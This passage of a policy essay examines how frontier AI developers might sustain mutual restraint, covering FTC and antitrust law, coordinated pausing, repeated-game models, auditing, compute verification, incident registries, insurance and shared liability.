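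Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but must show its compliance another way. Signing is therefore mostly a choice about how to satisfy a regulator, and is weak evidence of any duty to rivals. xAI's decision to accept only the safety chapter is still a little surprising, because the company had missed its own deadline for a voluntary safety framework.

### Broken promises as deceptive practices

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both consumer-protection and competition law, can act on a broken promise without an AI statute because it already has power over deceptive business practices. These include statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, then sells one that no outsider has tested, customers who chose it for that reason have not got what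 they paid for, even though no law required the testing.

The FTC has long applied this reasoning to privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its promises to users about their data. Facebook settled by accepting an order governing its conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek a fine once the company violates an order.

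Safety promises are harder to enforce under consumer law. A company that says it "may consider" a pause has promised very little, and one that openly changes its policy before acting differently has arguably deceived nobody. A pledge to a government may never have influenced a customer. Consumer law, like the state statutes, therefore exposes companies to the most legal risk when their promises are exact.

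In April 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims but should not become a general AI regulator (Koenig, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, 2026). In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands. The FTC is not known to have accused either company of breaking the law.

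### Pressure without a statute

A June 2026 executive order asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable, its two most advanced models, until 1 July. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners.

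A developer that has watched a rival lose its best products for 18 days is unlikely to treat the government's next request as optional. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. But under a proper licensing law, companies would know what a model must do to pass and how to appeal. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without published criteria, the only rule other developers can learn from Anthropic's experience is to stay on good terms with officials.

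This kind of order does not make the developers a society. Martin Wight distinguished systems of independent states from "suzerain" systems, in which one power stands above the others, as imperial China stood above its tributaries. The tributaries might behave in an orderly way, but their main obligations were to the dominant power. The developers were in a similar position in June. Anthropic withdrew its models because the Commerce Department made it, and OpenAI limited a release because officials asked, but neither company took on any obligation to the other.

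Published law is more promising than private pressure because it applies the same rule to every company and lets each one see what its rivals have promised. It also reduces careful companies' fear that careless competitors will undercut them. A rule-bound society could develop under such laws. A developer objecting when a rival did only the legal minimum would be better evidence of one than compliance.

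### Sharing warnings and agreeing to wait

The main American law against cartels, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, a test called the rule of reason. A few kinds, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements between competitors to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se.

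If Anthropic warned Google that a certain prompt gets past both companies' safeguards, the warning would usually be lawful under the rule of reason. Each company would remain free to decide what to fix, when to launch and what to charge, and both products might become safer. But if the two agreed that neither would release a stronger model before June, a court could see this as no different from two oil producers agreeing to pump less. Customers would wait longer than they would under competition, and neither company would risk losing them to the other.

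A good motive may not make the agreement legal. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by failed safety tests, since the dangers of AI fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it to risk years of litigation and triple damages on that possibility.

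Much useful cooperation goes further than a warning but stops short of a joint delay. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for it than the debate suggests. The companies have still been cautious. Just Security quotes Chris Meserole's testimony that the Frontier Model Forum's members had discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it, because of antitrust concerns. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that the same concerns may keep companies from jointly testing unreleased models, which would help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released ones in 2025. A company that would rather not show its work to a rival can also use antitrust as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its concern is real.

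### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to make it safe.
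5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme was promising but named antitrust law as an obstacle. They described several ways to set it up, and Felstead's analysis shows how much the legal risk varies between them.

If each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause, the antitrust risk is small because there is no agreement, but no developer can rely on the others to stop. A formal agreement to pause solves that problem but carries the greatest legal risk. Alternatively, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still keep another's product off the market. If a statute requires the pause, the antitrust problem largely disappears because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

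Felstead also notes that a pause needs commitments, notice to the other companies, checks, and consequences for cheating. Each of these would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them. The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They also cite the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and object only to "collective restraint" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made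 illegal agreement*, 2026).

To win, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 1939 that rivals can conspire without meeting, if each knows that the others are invited to act together and then takes part. In 2007 it held that similar behaviour alone is not enough. Amodei's essay was an invitation, and three rivals welcomed it in public. But none of them accepted a date or a limit, and the companies acted very differently afterwards, so the claim looks weak on the public evidence.

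The antitrust case depends on whether the rivals have bound themselves to one another, which is almost the same question that Bull's definition of a society raises. The companies' best legal defence is that they have not. A lawyer would strongly advise OpenAI against writing to Anthropic, "You promised us you would slow down." Some of the developers' silence about each other's conduct may therefore come from legal caution rather than indifference. This only partly excuses them, because complaining that xAI had failed to publish a safety report would not have restricted anyone's output.

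### Letters, guidance and exemptions

Companies that want to cooperate can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. The department restarted the programme in July 2026 after a gap of about five years. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026) reports that answers used to take three to six months and may now take longer because the department is short of staff. The letter does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

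General guidance would be quicker to use, but the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026 they asked for views on new ones, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

Only Congress can protect companies from private lawsuits as well. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would create an exemption for companies that share information about serious AI security risks, or that jointly delay or limit the training or release of models to reduce those risks. The risks include help with weapons, loss of human oversight, and AI that improves itself dangerously. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely to address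 these risks.

Before a joint delay, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department of the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need its approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make the risks worse overall. It would have to keep the notice confidential, so customers might never learn why a product was late. The bill explicitly excludes price-fixing and dividing up markets from its protection for information-sharing, but does not repeat this exclusion for joint delays.

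The administration has shown little enthusiasm for the idea. In April, Omeed Assefi, then the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, warned AI companies about unlawful collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). In August, Ferguson cited near-weekly model releases, which pacing would slow, as a sign of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Three days after Amodei's essay, Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October, companies had approached Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.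 In his essay, Amodei had asked only for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations.

Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. He was right about most of what the companies have done since. OpenAI needed no permission to pause its own training, shelve a model or let evaluators in. But his view does not extend to the common capability limits that he and Greg Brockman proposed in November, because a limit that every developer agrees to looks much more like a restriction on output.

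### Collusion against the public

Rivals have used joint technical work to hold safety back. In 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. The companies' engineers had met regularly for years, and the Commission did not object to some of their cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. The carmakers followed a common rule, and it left the public breathing exhaust that could have been cleaner.

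AI developers could do something similar. They might agree on a weak test and call it the industry standard, or delay a product that only a smaller competitor was ready to launch. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about an exemption in November. Most opposed it but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

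There is a strong case for protecting shared warnings, because companies remain free to compete and the public benefits when the problems are fixed. Joint delays deserve more suspicion because they give safety researchers time but also relieve the companies of competitive pressure. If the danger is as serious as Amodei and Altman believe, banning all joint delays could do far more harm than late products would. But the companies that would benefit from a delay should not be the only ones to judge whether the danger justifies it, and a secret notice to the Justice Department gives the public very little chance to disagree.

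## Which institutions could make restraint last

Selfish rivals can keep a promise to hold back if each would lose more from the arrangement's collapse than it could gain by cheating. Whether they keep it depends largely on how soon a company would discover that its rival had cheated, as a small repeated game shows.

### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose two developers decide every quarter whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each earns 3, and if both race, each earns 1. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each developer values a payoff next quarter at d times the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1, so a patient developer has a high d.

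Suppose also that a company takes k quarters to notice that its rival is racing, after which both race for good. The cheat then earns 5 a quarter for k quarters and 1 a quarter from then on, while an honest company earns 3 a quarter indefinitely. Restraint pays at least as well as cheating when

3/(1 − d) ≥ [5(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏ]/(1 − d)

which simplifies to

dᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If a company notices cheating after one quarter, d has to be at least 0.5, so even a fairly impatient rival will keep its promise. If noticing takes four quarters, d has to be at least about 0.84. A rival with a d of 0.9 will still keep its promise in that case, because restraint is worth 30 to it and cheating only about 23.8.

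The contest might also have a 10% chance of ending each quarter, with nothing further for either side, for example because a government takes over both companies. The weight on the next quarter would then fall from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and 0.81⁴ is only about 0.43. Restraint would be worth 15.8 and cheating 17.3, so the same company would now break its promise. If its rival could notice the cheating in three quarters instead of four, the company would again keep its promise, since 0.81³ is about 0.53.

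The game is highly simplified. It has only two companies, neither ever mistakes an innocent act for cheating, and cheating gives no lasting lead. The payoffs stay the same however powerful the models become, and they leave out the public, which would suffer when the companies punished a breach by racing. The game also shows that restraint can last, but not that it will. If each company expects the other to race from the start, each does best by racing too.

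### Adding leads and disasters

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) build a model that includes lasting leads and the risk of disaster. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a complete stop) and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

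The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can sustain itself, but racing whatever happens can't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When λ = 0.9, a leader facing a rival determined to race earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down temporarily and 0.345 if it races. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would be better off if both slowed down.

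Secrecy matters most when firms see a moderate danger to themselves. A firm that races unnoticed for a time L builds a lasting lead of L(1 − g), so pacing survives only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten L. But if firms see too little danger to themselves, monitoring will not make them pace.

The model's restraint is also less attractive to a leading company than Amodei's version, under which no company loses a commercial advantage. In the model's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is ahead slows or stops while the other races to catch up. If safety research is already too far behind, the leader never stops. This is an argument for starting early, though steady progress in safety research is only an assumption of the model.

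Both firms also have to trust each other. Asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis said "I think so". Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was "very hard". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, somewhat better monitoring can make matters worse, because a firm that will soon learn of its rival's stop prefers to wait and stop second. A little transparency could therefore be worse than none, and monitoring helps again only once it is fast enough.

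*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence of how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs, each choosing in every round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often participants chose the unsafe move, and neither did their general attitude to risk.

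The opponent's last move mattered more. In the fullest analyses, of 338 people, the odds of an unsafe move were roughly 80 to 90% higher after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers explored these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the players were not executives and their choices endangered nobody else. Still, the results suggest that telling developers how dangerous racing is may restrain them less than showing them that their rivals are being careful.

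### Standing outside audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for permanent auditing. Outside experts would check developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, including staff interviews and records of how a company divides its computing power. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. Auditors would specify the conditions under which each finding is valid, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held, since a report on last month's model may be of little use for judging this month's.

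The plan has four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Level 2 relies less on the company's own statements and is the near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4. Brundage and colleagues concede that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

Current audits are better at checking safety practices than at detecting secret training runs, which is a serious problem for any agreement to slow down. At the lower audit levels, an auditor can catch a company that tests its models badly, but a company hiding a training run would also leave it out of the records it gives the auditor.

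Auditors also need to be free to displease their clients. The plan includes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. It also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with power to withdraw accreditation, modeled on the board Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect American accounting firms. The plan leaves open who should pay auditors, but recommends research into alternatives to payment by the companies they audit.

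Government testing can also fail because the evaluator lacks authority or staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory federal evaluation before release and found that the evaluator could not block a model. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed evaluator would provide very little restraint.

In the repeated game, k falls only if the rival learns of a breach. The rival may learn nothing from an audit report that goes to the company's own board, with a redacted version for the public. Developers that agreed on a limit could instead let the auditor tell all of them only whether each company had kept to it. This would reveal few trade secrets and give a rival clear grounds to complain about a breach.

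### Verifying training runs

Any agreement to slow down needs a way to check that rivals are keeping to it. Anthropic, for example, has offered to pause only if other developers also do so "in a verifiable manner", as quoted in Lawfare.

An evaluator might start by comparing the chip-hours available to a company with the use recorded in its logs. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its logs account for 60 million, the evaluator would ask about the other 12 million. The chips may have been idle, under repair or training an undisclosed model. To find out, the evaluator would need access to data centres and billing records, including those for rented computers.

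This method works best for large training runs, but AI agents that do research can run on the same chips, and in much the same way, as agents that serve customers. A company could report a billion hours of ordinary use and still be building its next model faster than it had agreed to. Evaluators would have to know what the agents were working on, which is much more sensitive information than a count of chips. A limit on computing power also doesn't restrain progress that comes from new training methods that need less of it.

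Verification is probably the most valuable addition to an agreement limiting the pace of AI development, because it reduces the time a company can cheat unnoticed. But the developers have not yet agreed on a common limit to verify.

### A shared incident registry

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a database of AI incidents that insurers would build and share. The report's contributors include insurers and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The report also recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous register at NIST, the US standards agency. The register would resemble the one NASA runs for aviation, to which pilots report mistakes and near misses.

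A registry can fail because it defines reportable incidents poorly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, while vague definitions lead companies to report different things. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

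According to Trout and colleagues, companies sometimes bury the findings of investigations for fear that the findings could be used as evidence of negligence. The Frontier Model Forum notes that even when an authority receives reports, it may not have the capacity to act on them.

Anonymous reporting to an incident registry would encourage honesty, but rivals can't hold a company to a promise if they don't know which company broke it. Two registries would work better, one for anonymous reports of near misses and one for named reports of serious incidents. Neither would do much to expose secret racing, since a company can exceed an agreed pace for months without an accident. A registry would mainly make the danger harder for companies to ignore. This matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is possible only if companies believe that racing is dangerous enough.

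### A body that can grade or expel

The idea for the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning predates the September alarm. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces it to a July essay by Hassabis, which called for an American-led body like FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already holding talks before Amodei's public call.

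FINRA's power comes mostly from the law. American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong, so expulsion can close a business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, also reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals. The three AI companies plan a body without government oversight, so a developer it expelled could keep selling its models.

Membership would therefore have to bring something a company can't easily do without. Government buyers could require audits, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and insurers could consider the body's standards when deciding whom to cover. Even then, expelling a member would end the body's inspections of the company that most needed them. INPO, the American nuclear operators' institute, instead kept grading a failing member in front of its peers. That seems a better starting point for AI developers, with a regulator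 to take over if a low grade doesn't lead the company to improve.

The planned body could also fail by being too lenient with its founders. Outside directors and published criteria would reduce this risk. Individual grades could stay confidential at first, but someone outside the three companies would have to see them.

### Insurance and shared liability

Insurance could give rivals a financial reason to care about one another's safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes requiring it only from the few developers at the frontier, and only for specified catastrophes. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more in cover, and insuring itself through a subsidiary would not count.

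Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell so much cover. Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry cover them jointly at a higher price if they did not. Trout works for AIUC, a company that helps to insure AI, so the proposal deserves some suspicion. But history supports it, since nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals, including the one owned by nuclear operators.

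Insurance premiums alone would do little to restrain developers. Insurers told Trout that much smaller policies might cost 6 to 10% of the maximum payout each year. At those rates, $2 billion of cover might cost a careful developer $120 million a year and a careless one $200 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the $80 million difference is about a day and a half of sales, which wouldn't persuade it to delay a model by six weeks. The insurer's inspections, and its power to refuse cover that the law requires, would matter much more.

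Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for part of the damage (economists call this moral hazard). *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists randomness of losses as one condition for insurability, and a decision to race is not random. Even a mutual could have the wrong incentives. Trout warns that a sole insurer might save money by keeping the industry's standards low, because courts often judge negligence against normal industry practice. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

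Shared liability is the most promising element. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an American nuclear accident, all reactor operators jointly cover about the next $13 billion, and the government deals with the rest. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, along with catastrophe bonds, which would pass some of the risk to investors. If Google had to help pay for a disaster at Meta, it would have a good reason to ask what Meta's auditor had found, and Meta would find it hard to deny that Google had a legitimate interest.

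No private insurance pool could cover the worst cases, and insurance is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to compensate. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States alone. The first two layers of the nuclear scheme would cover a little over 0.1% of that.

### Bull's five institutions among developers

The table matches Bull's five institutions to what AI developers now have or plan, with sanctions in place of war.

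| Bull's institution | Nearest equivalent among developers | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| International law | State and European statutes, joint pledges and the planned authority's standards | States consent to the law that binds them, but companies must obey legislatures |
| Diplomacy | The Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel and joint statements | Antitrust law limits what competitors may settle between them |
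| Balance of power | Several developers within a few months of one another | A close contest also makes a small lead worth cheating for |
| Management by the great powers | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planning standards | Other developers have not accepted their leadership, and governments can overrule them |
| War | Bad grades, lost insurance, exclusion from shared warnings or, at worst, renewed racing | Companies have no lawful use of force, and racing endangers bystanders |

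Of these institutions, the balance of power fits AI developers worst. Developers of similar strength can punish one another, as states can, but their similar strength also makes each one afraid of falling behind, and players in the experiment took more risks when they had that fear. A balance of power therefore helps restraint only if companies can also see what their rivals are doing.

Sanctions are the other difficult case. In Fudenberg and Koh's simplest arrangement, any breach makes both firms race forever. That threat can deter breaches in theory, but carrying it out would create the danger the agreement was meant to prevent, and a single false alarm could trigger it. Developers would do better with penalties that fall mainly on the offender and end when it complies, such as a published finding, a higher insurance premium or the loss of a government contract. Most of these depend on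 insurers or governments, because rivals that jointly punish a competitor risk an antitrust suit.

### What a sense of obligation could add

In the repeated game, self-interest and patience are enough to make a company follow a rule, even if it doesn't feel bound by it, as long as its rival can detect cheating quickly enough. This is a strong argument for funding detection before trying to improve anyone's sense of duty.

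A sense of duty could still matter when the numbers are close. Suppose a company's managers dislike breaking their word, so that a quarter of secret racing is worth 4.5 to them instead of 5. Restraint then requires dᵏ to be at least (4.5 − 3)/(4.5 − 1), or about 0.429. With a d of 0.81 and a delay of four quarters, dᵏ is about 0.430, so the agreement that failed earlier now barely holds.

On the self-interest account, fear for the company's reputation would often have the same effect. But a secret breach damages a company's reputation only if somebody finds out, whereas managers with a conscience know about it from the first day. The two explanations therefore differ most about what companies do when they expect nobody to notice. Outsiders have almost no evidence about that, and good verification would start to provide some.

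Even purely selfish rivals also need a shared rule for what counts as racing, and someone to interpret it. In the game, both companies know what counts, but real developers can sincerely disagree about whether a new training method or a larger team of research agents breaks a promise to go slowly. Without an agreed definition, honest companies may accuse each other of breaking the promise, and a company that breaks it deliberately will always have an excuse.

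A sense of obligation may do the most good among employees. An evaluator can't learn everything from chips and logs, but an engineer who thinks the company is bound by its promise can say where to look, just as engineers alerted the regulator at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. An AI developer that wanted its rivals to trust it would protect employees who do this.
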